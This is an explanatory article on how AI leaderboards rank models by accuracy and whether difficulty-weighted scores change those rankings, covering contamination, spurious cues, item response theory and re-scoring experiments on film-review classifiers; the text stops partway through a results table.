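# Accuracy leaderboards and difficulty-weighted scores: what rankings of AI models hide, and whether weighting corrects it

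## What a leaderboard score counts and what it leaves out

A leaderboard is a public table that ranks AI models by their scores on a shared test. The test, or benchmark, is a fixed set of questions or examples with known answers. Each question or example is called an item, or in some papers a "sample" or "instance". Most leaderboards rank by accuracy, the share of items a model answers correctly, which gives an easy item as much credit as a hard one. Some researchers argue that this makes models look more capable than they are and can put the wrong model on top, so they propose scores that weight each item by its difficulty.

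Arunkumar, Mishra and Bryan describe the traditional leaderboard procedure in *A Visual Exploration of Fair Evaluation for Machine Learning*. Organisers split their data into training, development and test sets, and publish the first two. Developers train a model on the training set, check it on the development set, and submit it to the organisers, who run it on the private test set. Their example is the leaderboard for Physical IQA, a set of questions about how everyday objects behave. It lists models in order of accuracy and plots them against the score of people who answered the same questions. Many test sets are now public too, including the answers.

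A leaderboard score is the average of a model's marks, one for each correct answer and zero for each wrong one. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences. Of these, 81.3% relied at least partly on exact matching, which gives credit only when the response equals the reference answer. Only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, so a reader often cannot tell whether a small lead is more than luck.

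### Scores that are too high, rankings that are wrong

Critics of accuracy scores make two separate complaints. The first is that scores are inflated, so a model that gets 90% on a reading test is worse at reading than the score suggests. The second is that the rankings are wrong, with a better model placed below a worse one. Mishra and Arunkumar (2021) drew this distinction in *How Robust are Model Rankings* and argued that earlier work had documented inflation but had not examined the rankings.

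A leaderboard can rank models correctly even when their scores are wrong, for example when a flaw in the test adds ten points to every score. Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, found roughly this pattern for contamination, the leakage of test items into training data. They compared each model's answers on original items with its answers on paraphrases, since a model that has memorised an item should do better on the wording it saw. Models that other researchers had deliberately trained on test items scored about 19 percentage points higher on the original wording. Among 47 public models, from families such as Llama 3 and Qwen1.5, the rankings on original and paraphrased items were almost identical, with a rank correlation of 0.997, and no model moved more than three places. In a simulation, the order changed noticeably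 only once leakage raised some models' scores by about 16 points more than others'.

Those are older models, and uneven leakage does occur. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) examined four recent base models, which have not yet been trained to act as assistants. After answering a question, some of them went on to write out other items from the same test word for word, with the answers. When the researchers marked every leaked item wrong, ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base's average across 20 benchmarks fell from 85.17 to 68.55, and it dropped from first place to last. The lower score probably understates the model's ability, since it could probably solve some of those items unaided. But the researchers counted only complete matches, so they may have missed other leaks.

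Inflation changes a leaderboard's order when it raises some models' scores much more than others'. The complaint about easy and hard items also depends on differences between models, because if every model's correct answers had the same mix of easy and hard items, no choice of weights could change the order.

### Models X and Y

Mishra and Arunkumar imagine two models. Model X solves all the easy questions and none of the hard ones, while model Y solves some hard questions but fewer questions overall. They ask whether Y should rank higher.

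A hypothetical test has 80 easy items and 20 hard ones. Model X correctly answers 76 easy items and 2 hard ones, for an accuracy of 78%. Model Y correctly answers 64 easy items and 10 hard ones, for 74%. A leaderboard would show X four points ahead. Readers couldn't tell from those two scores that Y solves half the hard items and X a tenth, or that Y misses 16 easy items and X only 4.

The best model for a user depends on what the user will ask it. Arunkumar and colleagues imagine a chocolate factory where a model monitors the robots. Temperature and consistency vary little and unusual inputs are rare, so the factory should buy X, which gets the most cases right. If half of a user's questions were hard, and the models' success rates on easy and hard questions stayed the same, X would answer 52.5% of all the questions correctly and Y 65%. This user might still hesitate to choose Y, because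 it fails one easy question in five, and people may find such failures harder to forgive or anticipate.

Weighted accuracy builds a preference of this kind into the score. The score is the sum of the weights of the items a model answers correctly, divided by the sum of all the weights. With equal weights, it is ordinary accuracy. If each easy item counts 1 and each hard item counts 2, the weights add up to 80 + 40 = 120. X then earns 76 + 4 = 80, and Y earns 64 + 20 = 84.

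| Model | Easy items correct (of 80) | Hard items correct (of 20) | Accuracy | Weighted accuracy, hard items double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 76 | 2 | 78% | 66.7% |
| Y | 64 | 10 | 74% | 70.0% |

Y now leads, and the two would tie if a hard item counted one and a half times as much as an easy one. A wrong answer earns nothing here. Some metrics subtract marks for it, which is a penalty rather than a weight.

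Both scores also fell. Any model that does better on easy items than on hard ones will lose points when the hard ones count for more, whether or not its original score was misleading. The fall alone therefore doesn't show that 78% was too high, though *Our Evaluation Metric Needs an Update to Encourage Generalization* (Mishra, Arunkumar and colleagues, 2020) presents lower scores of this sort as a remedy for inflation.

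Real models sometimes resemble X and Y. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *EIP*, scored 30 language models on 35,550 questions with a method that gives more credit for hard ones. It ranked Qwen2-0.5B, with an accuracy of 20.2%, above DeepSeek-Chat-Lite, with 30.49%. Qwen2-0.5B, the smaller model, had solved 5.5% of the hard questions, and DeepSeek-Chat-Lite had solved 2.4%. This difference is weak grounds for reversing their order, because both models failed nearly all the hard questions and many of the questions were multiple choice, where a lucky guess counts as a solution.

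Accuracy also leaves out differences that have little to do with difficulty. Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, compared two models whose totals differed by seven correct answers out of 5,761 on BBH, a collection of reasoning tasks. One was better at putting adjectives in the right order, the other at logical deduction. Another pair differed by four answers on 250 questions about humorous edits to names. One of them did about 30 points better when the correct option was A, and the other about 35 points better when it was C. These gaps look more like a quirk of the multiple-choice format than a difference in skill.

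MMLU is a widely used test of 14,042 multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects. Paquin and Jain (2026), in *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?*, analysed the results of 1,000 models and found that the overall ranking matches accuracy in other subjects more closely than accuracy in science and mathematics. A user who picked the top 50 models by total score for work heavy in reasoning would miss about 22% of the top 50 on the science and mathematics questions. Separate scores for each subject would address that problem more directly than giving hard questions extra weight.

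### How far apart two rankings are

Most studies of weighting rank the same models under two scores and measure how much the order changes. A common measure is Kendall's tau, which is the number of model pairs that both rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Ties need a correction. Tau is 1 for identical rankings and -1 for exactly reversed ones.

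A third model, Z, correctly answers 60 easy items and 1 hard one. Its accuracy is 61%, and its weighted accuracy, with hard items counting double, is 51.7%. The order of the three models is X, Y, Z by accuracy and Y, X, Z by weighted accuracy. Two of the three pairs keep their order and one, X–Y, changes, so Kendall's tau is (2 - 1)/3, or 0.33.

The same swap would barely change tau in a longer list. Thirty models form 435 pairs, so tau stays above 0.99 if two neighbours trade places. Zhang and colleagues report a tau of 0.849 between accuracy and their own score for 30 models, so, ties aside, about 33 pairs changed order. For the four base models in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, five of the six pairs changed order once leaked items earned no points, giving a tau of -0.67. Tau can be high even when the order changes at the very top of the table, which may be the only part a buyer reads.

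### Why some items are easier than others

Critics of accuracy have paid particular attention to spurious cues, which are surface patterns that happen to go with the right answer and let a model succeed without doing the task. Mishra and Arunkumar give the example of a model that classifies film reviews as favourable or unfavourable. If the model has learned to associate "not" with unfavourable reviews, it may misclassify a review that contains the phrase "not bad". It can easily classify reviews where the cue and the answer agree, even if it understands little of them.

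A model can get many items right from such cues alone. SNLI is a set of sentence pairs, and a model must decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple text classifier that saw only the second sentence. It was right 67% of the time, against 34.3% for always giving the most common answer, because the people who wrote the sentences had habits, such as using "nobody" or "no" to produce a contradiction. The researchers then called the items this classifier got right easy and the rest hard, and retested three of the strongest models of the time. The best scored 86.5% overall, with 93.4% on the easy items and 72.7% on the hard ones.

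Newer benchmarks have the same weakness. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained a small language model to choose among the answer options without seeing the question. On MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU with ten options per question, it scored 41%, compared with 10% for random guessing. This proves that a shortcut exists, but as they point out, a model that can read the question doesn't necessarily use it. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, tested models that developers have released. They removed the images from six benchmarks of questions about pictures and videos, and four models, including Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, kept on average 70–80% of their accuracy. Some of that accuracy may come from legitimate inference from the text or general knowledge, but little of it can be evidence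 that the models can interpret images.

Items can also be hard because they are out-of-distribution (OOD), meaning that they differ systematically from a model's training data. Mishra and Arunkumar give the example of an assistant that developers might train on clear requests such as "where is the nearest restaurant", only for a user to say "I'm hungry". In the 2020 study, Mishra and colleagues trained ten models on short film reviews by experts, then tested them on similar reviews and on long ones by ordinary viewers. The models made errors more often as the test reviews grew less similar to the training text.

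That experiment worked because the researchers knew exactly what the models had learned from. It is harder to tell what would be new to a model trained on much of the internet. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) avoided this problem by training a small model from scratch on simple stories that should contain no spelling mistakes, so that a typo would be new to it.

### What makes an item count as hard

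A weighted score needs a measure of each item's difficulty, which researchers have obtained in several ways. Mishra and colleagues treated the items least similar to the training data as the hardest. Mishra and Arunkumar also counted an item as easy if simple models usually got it right. *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* (2026) considers whether a model's confidence in its own answer could replace collecting answers from many solvers. Zhang and colleagues infer difficulty from failures across many models, as does item response theory (IRT), a family of statistical models from educational testing. Difficulty can also be measured by how long people need to answer or how hard they judge an item to be. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) cites as examples the mathematics benchmark MATH, which has five difficulty levels, and the science benchmark GPQA,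 for which experts rated the questions.

These measures can disagree. *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes a test on Indian financial regulation whose annotators labelled 406 items easy, medium or hard by the number of reasoning steps. Accuracy fell steadily from easy to hard for only three of the twelve models, so for the other nine the labels did not match what was difficult for the model. Giving the "hard" items extra weight would have rewarded success on questions that were not consistently harder for most of the models.

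There is still some reason to care about hard items. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) reports that training language models on items of one difficulty helped less the further the test items were from that level, in either direction. If skill carries over so poorly, a high score on easy items is weak evidence about hard ones, and a score that gives hard items more weight might be a better guide. Bean and colleagues use the term construct validity for how well a score supports claims about what it is supposed to measure. Y's 70% could have more construct validity than X's 78%, or it could reflect only a different choice of what to reward. Does weighting by difficulty measure capability better than accuracy does, or only measure something else?

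## Theory: when weighting items can change a ranking

Giving hard items extra weight lowered the scores of both X and Y, but it lowered X's more. Two models trade places only if the leader loses more points than the other model and the difference is larger than its original lead.

### The covariance identity

Let a correct answer count as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Weighted accuracy is then the average of weight times correctness, divided by the average weight. The covariance of two quantities is the average of their product minus the product of their averages, and it is positive when they tend to rise together. So the average of weight times correctness equals the average weight times accuracy, plus the covariance of weight and correctness. Dividing by the average weight gives an identity:

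weighted accuracy = accuracy + covariance(weight, correctness) / average weight

When hard items count double in the test that models X and Y took, the average weight is 1.2. X's covariance of -0.136, divided by this average, lowers its accuracy of 78% by 11.3 points. Y's covariance of -0.048 lowers its accuracy of 74% by 4 points. X starts 4 points ahead but loses 7.3 more than Y, so it ends 3.3 points behind. Two models swap places only when the difference between their covariance terms is larger than the difference in their accuracy.

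If a test has only two weights, the covariance is the product of four factors: the share of easy items, the share of hard items, the extra weight on a hard item, and the success rate on hard items minus the rate on easy ones. For X, that is 0.8 × 0.2 × 1 × (0.10 - 0.95) = -0.136. Only the last factor differs between models. Success drops from easy to hard items by 85 percentage points for X and 30 for Y. When hard items count 1.5 times as much as easy ones, X loses 6.2 points and Y loses 2.2, so both score 71.8%. If both models' success had dropped by the same amount, X would have kept its four-point lead at any weight.

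Items that both models solve, or both miss, cannot affect their order. Suppose models X and Y differ on only 20 items, with X solving 12 easy ones and Y solving 8 hard ones. For Y to overtake X, the heaviest item must count more than 12/8, or 1.5, times as much as the lightest. If one model solves everything another solves and something more, no positive weights can put it behind.

### Three reasons to weight

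The identity holds for any weights, so it does not help in choosing them. The choice depends on the purpose of the score, which may be to estimate an underlying ability that the test measures imperfectly, to match the mix of cases a model will be used on, or to express the view that success on a hard item is worth more. Economists have a similar problem with survey data, and *What Are We Weighting For?*, a guide written for them, recommends weighting when the goal is to describe a population and the sample does not represent it.

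A test set is also a sample, and it may not represent a user's work. Importance weights correct for this by multiplying each type of item by its frequency in use divided by its frequency in the test. For a user whose questions are half easy and half hard, an easy item on the 80–20 test counts 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and a hard one 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. These weights reproduce the earlier figures for such a user, 52.5% for X and 65% for Y. If only 5% of cases in the chocolate factory are hard, the factory should give hard items less weight than a plain leaderboard does. An easy item then counts about 1.19 and a hard one 0.25, so X scores 90.8% and Y 78.5%.

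Any set of positive weights corresponds to some mix of questions. Counting hard items double gives the accuracy a user could expect if a third of their questions were hard, and X and Y tie for a user with about 27% hard questions. Anyone who proposes weighting by difficulty because it better reflects real use is therefore making a claim about what people ask, which could be checked against records of their questions. The calculation is also accurate only if the model's success rate on each type of question is the same in use as in the test, which may not be true if the user's hard questions are hard for different reasons.

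Weights that express value need a different kind of evidence. Suppose a correct answer to an easy request saves a programmer 10 minutes and a correct answer to a hard one saves an hour. On the 100 test items, X saves 880 minutes and Y saves 1,240, so Y is more useful. But suppose also that nobody checks the easy answers and each wrong one takes an hour to repair, while the programmer checks hard answers anyway and loses no time on wrong ones. The net savings are then 640 minutes for X and 280 for Y. If models answer every item, the proper weight for an item is the difference in value between a right answer and a wrong one, which here is 70 minutes for an easy item and 60 for a hard one. Easy items should therefore get slightly more weight, even though a correct hard answer saves six times as much time as a correct easy one.

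Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2020), in *Utility is in the Eye of the User*, treat a leaderboard as a consumer of models whose utility, or benefit, depends only on a model's rank. A gain in accuracy that leaves the rank unchanged adds no utility for the leaderboard, although it may help someone who uses the model. In their example, a simple word-counting model scores 78% on a task, a somewhat better one 81% and the leader 92%. A small, fast model with 85% might suit many people, but the leaderboard gives nobody a reason to build it. Users also care about running costs, speed, fairness, and how well a model performs on unfamiliar or deliberately misleading input.

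Because users differ, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky conclude that no ranking can satisfy everyone. They want leaderboards to publish figures such as model size and energy use, and to let visitors re-rank the models with their own weights. For a group with similar needs, organisers could ask what people would pay to cut a model's response time from 200 to 100 milliseconds. They could also infer preferences from the models people choose, though few companies publish such data. Their proposal weights qualities like speed and accuracy, but the same argument applies to items, so one official set of difficulty weights cannot suit everyone. A table with separate columns for easy and hard items would let the factory and the programmer each find the model that suits them best.

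### Weights for estimating an ability

Some advocates of weighting want a better measure of general capability, without a particular user in mind. Educational testing has a long literature on weighting, because examiners have to decide whether solving a hard question deserves more credit than solving an easy one.

In the simplest IRT model, the Rasch or one-parameter model, the probability of a correct answer depends only on the gap between the test-taker's ability, θ, and the item's difficulty, δ:

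P(correct) = exp(θ - δ) / (1 + exp(θ - δ))

In the Rasch model, solving a hard item should not earn more credit than solving an easy one, even though a test-taker with an ability of 1 has a 73% chance of solving an item of difficulty 0 and only a 12% chance of solving one of difficulty 3.

Suppose a test-taker solves exactly one of those two items. The probability of solving only the easy one, divided by the probability of solving only the hard one, is exp(3), or about 20. Ability cancels out of this ratio, so the ratio is the same for weak and strong test-takers. Knowing which item someone solved therefore gives no information about ability beyond the fact that they solved exactly one. Someone who solves only the hard item has also failed the easy one, and that failure is as good evidence against ability as the success is for it.

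The same holds for any number of items. The number correct is a sufficient statistic, meaning that it carries all the information about ability that the answers contain. Sijtsma, Ellis and Borsboom (2024) note in *Recognize the Value of the Sum Score, Psychometrics’ Greatest Accomplishment* that the Rasch model can be derived from this property and a few general conditions. Unequal positive weights only add noise. They can't change the order that test-takers would have on average, because the chance of success on every item rises with ability, and so the expected weighted score does too.

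Models X and Y do not fit the Rasch model. In that model, the natural logarithm of the odds of success equals θ - δ, so log-odds should fall by the same amount from easy items to hard ones for every test-taker. X's log-odds fall by 5.1, from 2.94 to -2.20, while Y's fall by 1.4, from 1.39 to 0. A difference that large is unlikely to be luck, even on 100 items. If it is real, X is better at whatever the easy items require, Y is better at whatever the hard ones require, and a single score for each model cannot describe both abilities.

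The two-parameter model allows items to differ in discrimination, α, as well as in difficulty:

P(correct) = exp(α(θ - δ)) / (1 + exp(α(θ - δ)))

When an item's discrimination α is high, the chance of success climbs steeply around the item's difficulty, so the item separates test-takers just below that level from those just above it. All the information about ability is now in the sum of the discriminations of the solved items, not in the number correct, so the right weights are the discriminations. An item with α = 2 counts four times as much as one with α = 0.5, whatever their difficulties.

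A test might have an easy item with a difficulty of 0 and a discrimination of 2, and a hard item with a difficulty of 3 and a discrimination of 0.5. The ability that best explains solving only the easy item is about 1.26, while the ability that best explains solving only the hard item is about -0.65. Test-takers with these two results have the same accuracy, but a difficulty-weighted score ranks the one with the lower estimated ability higher. In this model, difficulty weights improve on accuracy only to the extent that harder items also discriminate better.

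An item can be hard because its official answer is wrong, and strong models may then fail it more often than weak ones. Rodriguez, Barrow and colleagues allow for this in *Evaluation Examples Are Not Equally Informative*, where they fit item response theory (IRT) to a leaderboard of question-answering systems. In their model, an item's discrimination can be negative, which suggests an error in the item, and its "feasibility" caps every system's chance of answering correctly. A score that weights items only by how many models failed them would give such faulty items some of the largest weights.

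One problem with weighting by discrimination is that the discriminations have to be estimated. Sijtsma and colleagues simulated tests with the two-parameter model and compared how well the number correct and an ability estimate from a fitted IRT model tracked the test-takers' true abilities. In many conditions the number correct did better, and where it did worse, the difference was small. When the true relation between ability and success departed from the curve the model assumes, the number correct often did much better. Each simulated test-taker had a single ability by construction, so these results are weak evidence about a case like X and Y. But they do show that weights that are right in theory can do worse than equal weights once they have to be estimated.

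The number correct is a sound basis for ranking even when it does not carry all the information about ability. Grayson proved in 1988 that, in the two- and three-parameter models and a wider class, the share of test-takers above any given level of ability never falls as the number correct rises. The proof assumes a single ability, items that depend on each other only through that ability, and a chance of success that never falls as ability rises. Sijtsma and colleagues complain that the field largely ignored this result. In *Practical Implications of Sum Scores Being Psychometrics’ Greatest Accomplishment*, McNeish (2025) reported no major disagreements with their defence of the plain score, although they had singled out his earlier work as highly critical of such scores.

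### Guessing, and why hard items still matter

Multiple-choice tests bring in luck. The three-parameter model adds g, the chance that a test-taker with very little ability picks the right option, which *The 3PL model (3PLM)* puts at 0.25 for a question with four options:

P(correct) = g + (1 - g) × L

Here L is the probability from the two-parameter model. It can be read as the chance that the test-taker knows the answer, assuming they guess when they don't. The best weight for telling apart test-takers of similar ability is then α × L / P(correct), where L / P(correct) is the share of their correct answers that come from knowledge rather than guessing.

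A weak model with an ability of 0 knows the answer to a four-option item with a difficulty of 3 and a discrimination of 1 only 4.7% of the time, but gets the item right 28.6% of the time. Only about 17% of its correct answers therefore reflect knowledge rather than guessing, compared with 92% on an easy item with a difficulty of -1. When comparing weak models, the hard item should get less than a fifth of the weight of the easy one, but difficulty weighting gives it more weight. For a strong model with an ability of 5, knowledge accounts for 97% of correct answers on the hard item, so the problem nearly disappears. These figures make the earlier doubt about ranking Qwen2-0.5B above a more accurate model because of a few hard questions more precise.

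A test still needs hard items to separate strong models from one another. In the two-parameter model, the information an item gives about a test-taker is α² × P × (1 - P), where α is the item's discrimination and P is the probability of a correct answer. It is greatest when P is 0.5. With a discrimination of 1, an item at the test-taker's level gives 0.25 units of information, and an item 3 units harder or easier gives 0.045. An item far too hard for every model on a leaderboard gives about as little information as one far too easy for all of them.

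Rodriguez and colleagues imagine a contestant, Ken, with an ability of 4, and a test with a third of its items at difficulties between 0 and 1, a third between 2 and 3, and a third between 6 and 7. They argue that a challenger will not reliably beat Ken until the challenger's ability exceeds 6, because the test has no items in the range where the two differ. Their argument depends on the items discriminating sharply. With a discrimination of 1, a challenger at 5 would be expected to lead Ken by about 8 percentage points. With a discrimination of 5, the two would give almost identical answers. In that case, extra weight on the hardest third would not help, because both would fail nearly all of it. The test would need new items with difficulties between 4 and 6.

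### When items call for more than one ability

The case for equal weights largely assumes that all items measure a single ability. Paquin and Jain's study of MMLU suggests that real benchmarks don't fit this assumption, since the overall MMLU ranking tracked some subjects better than others. If hard items need, say, long chains of reasoning and easy ones need mostly recall, giving hard items more weight shifts the score towards reasoning. That may be a good idea, but it is a decision about what to measure, and neither the number correct nor an IRT estimate can show that it is right.

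Two alternatives to accuracy can have opposite effects on a ranking based on the same answers. Hariri, Hinczewski and colleagues (2026), in *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling*, construct an example with eight questions and three models, here called P, Q and R. P solves six questions, Q solves five and R solves two, so accuracy puts P first. The Bradley–Terry method, also used to rate sports players, treats each question that one model solves and another misses as a win for the first. It puts Q first, because Q never loses to R, whereas P loses to R twice. Repeating the same pattern over millions of questions would not change either ranking, so more data would not settle the disagreement. Weighting by difficulty would extend P's lead, because P solves three questions that both of the others miss.

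### The cost in noise

A test's items are a sample of those its makers could have chosen, and a different sample would give a somewhat different score. Heavy weights make this worse because a few items then decide much of the result. The effective sample size measures the loss:

effective sample size = (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights)

The effective size of a weighted test is the number of equally weighted items that would give a score with the same amount of noise, provided that results vary about equally on every item. If 100 items have equal weights, the effective size is 100. If 20 of them are hard and count double, it is 120²/160 = 90. If the hard items count tenfold, it is 280²/2,080, or about 38. However large their weight becomes, the effective size never falls below 20, the number of hard items.

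The standard error is the typical size of the chance error in a score. For a model that gets half its answers right, the standard error is 5 percentage points with 100 items, 5.3 with 90 and 8.1 with 38. A benchmark that gives its hard items ten times the weight would need more than two and a half times as many items, with the same mix of easy and hard ones, to be as precise as it was with equal weights.

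Whether weighting is worth the added noise depends on how much the models really differ. X's four-point lead in accuracy has a standard error of about 4.8 points, assuming the two models' errors are independent and the split of 80 easy and 20 hard items is fixed. With hard items counting double, Y leads by 3.3 points with a standard error of 5.5. Chance could easily produce either lead. With hard items counting tenfold, Y leads by 24 points with a standard error of about 9, and chance is unlikely to produce a lead that large. The tenfold weights increased the gap by more than they increased the noise. If both models' success rates fell by the same amount from easy to hard items, tenfold weights would leave the gap unchanged and only add noise.

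The more weights vary relative to their average, the more they can reorder models and the more noise they add. Nearly equal weights therefore add little noise, but by the covariance identity they can only slightly change the gap between two models, however differently the models behave.

### Why different weights often give the same order

People who design tests for humans noticed long ago that elaborate weights seldom changed results much. Wilks gave a mathematical reason in *Weighting systems for linear functions of correlated variables* (1938). *Estimating Coefficients in Linear Models* (Wainer, 1976) explains the result: virtually any weighted combination gives the same prediction when there are enough variables that correlate with one another. This requires that the variables correlate positively and that a higher value of each means more of whatever is being predicted. A test item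 with a wrong official answer can violate both conditions.

Each item's outcome reflects partly what all the items have in common and partly something specific to that item. Over many items, the common part adds up, while the specific parts partly cancel. Changing the weights mainly alters how the specific parts combine, and these are already a small part of the total, so the total changes little.

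A calculation for the test of 80 easy and 20 hard items shows how much weighting can matter. Suppose that results vary equally on all items across a large group of AI models, and that any two items correlate at 0.1. Accuracy and the weighted score then correlate at 0.995 if hard items count double and at 0.94 if they count tenfold. Suppose instead that easy and hard items draw on unrelated skills, so that items correlate at 0.1 within each group and at zero between the groups. The correlations between accuracy and the weighted score then fall to 0.97 and 0.58.

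| Weight of a hard item | Effective sample size (of 100) | Correlation with accuracy, one shared skill | Correlation with accuracy, two unrelated skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90 | 0.995 | 0.97 |
| 10 | 38 | 0.94 | 0.58 |

Doubling the weight of the hard items barely changes the ranking, even in the extreme case where easy and hard items test unrelated skills, because the 80 easy items still outweigh the 20 hard ones. The ranking changes much only when the hard items are weighted heavily and test separate skills.

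*In Top-Down Decisions, Weighting Variables does Not Matter* (1998) applies Wilks's theorem to decisions that take the highest scorers first, such as hiring, and concludes that the rank order stays almost constant whatever the weights. The small changes that remain matter more on a leaderboard than in a large pool of job applicants. Even if the scores from two weightings correlate at 0.995, they still differ by about a tenth of the typical spread between models, and the leading models may be closer together than that. Changing the weights can then change which model comes first, but a swap between two models that close is poor evidence that the weights have revealed a real difference between them.

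Wainer also calculated how much accuracy a forecaster loses by giving every variable a weight of 0.5, when the variables are independent, on a common scale, and have ideal weights anywhere between 0.25 and 0.75. He put the loss at no more than 1/96 of the variation in the outcome per variable, but his calculation leaves out a factor of two. The correct figure is 1/48, or about 6% for three variables. That is still a small loss, and equal weights have an advantage on new data because nobody has to estimate them. Weights fitted to one sample partly reflect chance patterns in that sample, and so do difficulty weights based on the failures of a few dozen models.

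Bert Green, a psychometrician whom Wainer quotes, said that test makers had simply added up item scores ever since the Army Alpha, an early American intelligence test for recruits, and that most attempts at weighting items had brought relatively little improvement. AI models may differ in ways that recruits did not, so these results may not carry over to leaderboards. But Hariri and colleagues found that most of the ranking rules they tried on four mathematics competitions agreed closely with accuracy. The rules that weighted items by difficulty were among those that differed from it most.

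## Re-scoring experiments: three weighted metrics on film reviews

The current case for replacing accuracy with a difficulty-weighted score comes from two papers that used film reviews. Mishra and colleagues proposed one weighted metric in 2020, and Mishra and Arunkumar added two more in 2021. Both teams re-scored the same ten models, which classified reviews as favourable or unfavourable.

*Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness* (Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues, 2020), which studied how well such models cope with unfamiliar text, provided the set-up. The simplest of the ten, a bag-of-words model, uses only information about which words a review contains. Six others start from word2vec or GloVe, two ready-made tables that represent each word as a list of numbers. Two of the six combine the numbers for all the words, two use an LSTM, a network that processes a text word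 by word, and two use a CNN, which detects short phrases. The last three, BERT-base, BERT-large and RoBERTa-large, are transformers, the type of network behind today's chatbots. They were trained on large amounts of general text before they were given any reviews.

The models all learned from SST-2, a dataset of short expert reviews. The long reviews by ordinary viewers come from IMDb. The models are tiny by current standards, and they must pick one of two labels for every review.

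### WOOD: reviews unlike the training text

WOOD, the weighted out-of-distribution score, counts a review as hard if little in the training set resembles it. Mishra and colleagues compared each test review with every training review using semantic textual similarity, a computed estimate of how close two texts are in meaning. For each test review, they averaged the similarities for only the most similar part of the training set. They then sorted the test reviews from the highest average to the lowest and divided them into groups.

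The share of the training set to keep is a free choice, and the experiments used nine values between 1% and 100%. Keeping 1% shows whether the training set holds any close match to a test review. Keeping all of it reveals little, because the averages move towards 0.5 and the test reviews become hard to tell apart.

The 2020 version used three groups of reviews and the score A1 + 2A2 + 3A3, where A1 is the accuracy on the most familiar reviews and A3 the accuracy on the least familiar. A perfect model would get 6, so dividing the sum by 6 makes it comparable with accuracy. A model that scores 90%, 80% and 70% on three groups of equal size has an accuracy of 80% and a WOOD score of 76.7%. This version has no penalty for wrong answers, so the difference comes only from the weights.

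The main support for this measure was the finding that errors grow more common as similarity falls. On less familiar reviews, BERT-base was also less confident in its right answers and more confident in its wrong ones. But Mishra and colleagues conceded that difficulty does not always rise steadily as similarity falls, and suggested adding measures of shared words and phrases. They also warned that reviews from one dataset tend to share a style, a range of topics and a typical length. Even the least familiar review in SST-2 may therefore differ from reviews found elsewhere.

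### WSBias: reviews that simple classifiers get right

WSBias (weighted spurious bias) counts a review as easy if simple classifiers often label it correctly. Mishra and Arunkumar gave two algorithms for measuring this.

Algorithm 1 works within the test set. It first trains RoBERTa on a tenth of the test reviews, then discards them. RoBERTa converts each remaining review into a list of numbers, called its features. The algorithm trains two simple classifiers to predict labels from the features of a random subset of these reviews, then uses them to label the rest. It repeats this with a new random subset each time, and Arunkumar and colleagues mention 128 repetitions. A review's predictability score is the share of attempts to label it that were correct.

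Algorithm 2 uses the training set instead. Four simple classifiers learn from it and label each test review once. A review's score is the share of the four that labeled it correctly, so it can only be 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. Splitting the reviews into seven groups of equal size therefore requires putting some reviews with the same score into different groups.

Neither algorithm isolates spurious cues. Gururangan and colleagues gave their classifier only half of each sentence pair, so it could beat the baseline only by using a shortcut. The classifiers here are given the whole review, so they may label "a wonderful film" correctly because it is plainly favourable. Getting such a review right is not evidence that a model uses a shortcut.

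### WMProb: the model's own confidence

WMProb, or weighted maximum probability, uses the probability that a model assigns to the label it chooses. Mishra and Arunkumar argue that in safety-critical work, a model that makes mistakes with low confidence may be preferable to a more accurate model that makes them with high confidence. A user can send low-confidence cases to a person for review, but has no warning when the model is confident and wrong.

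The other two measures assign each review the same difficulty for every model, but WMProb's weights differ by model, so the same review may count seven times as much for one model as for another.

It is also unclear which answers get the larger weights. WMProb, as defined in the 2021 paper, gives more weight to confident answers, which fits its purpose. In a figure caption, the high-confidence group is accordingly the hardest, but in the discussion of the same results, high confidence is "easiest" and low confidence is "hardest". On their companion page, Arunkumar and colleagues write both that low-confidence reviews get more weight and that confident mistakes lower the score more.

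Weighted accuracy depends heavily on whether confident or unsure answers count more. Suppose a model classifies 45 of 50 reviews correctly when it is confident, and 30 of another 50 when it is unsure. Its accuracy is 75%. Its weighted accuracy is 80% if confident answers count double and 70% if unsure ones do.

### Groups, weights, rewards and penalties

All three metrics work the same way once the reviews are in order of difficulty. Mishra and Arunkumar divided the reviews into two to seven groups, either equal in size or covering equal ranges of the difficulty measure. In the basic scheme, the easiest group has a weight of 1, the next 2, and so on. They also tried weights that rise logarithmically or with the square of the group number.

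A right answer earns the review's weight times a reward, and a wrong one earns the weight times a penalty, which is zero or negative. The general formula is:

metric = 100 × sum(reward or penalty × weight) / sum(reward × weight)

The upper sum uses the reward for right answers and the penalty for wrong ones. The lower sum is a perfect model's total. With four groups, a reward of 1 and a penalty of -0.5, a right answer gains 1, 2, 3 or 4 points depending on the group, and a wrong one loses 0.5, 1, 1.5 or 2.

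Another option is to skip the groups and give each review a weight of 1/B, where B is its similarity or predictability. Under Algorithm 2, this weight is undefined when all four classifiers get a review wrong, because B is then zero. The paper does not explain what weight such reviews received.

### What happened on IMDb

The main results use seven groups of equal size, weights from 1 to 7, a reward of 1 and a penalty of -1. The appendix to the 2021 paper lists the models' rankings under each metric, so readers can count how many of the 45 pairs changed order and calculate Kendall's tau.

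| Metric | Models that changed place | Pairs reversed (of 45) | Kendall's tau with accuracy | Reported fall in scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WSBias, Algorithm 1 | 8 of 10 | 10 | 0.56 | 25–63% |
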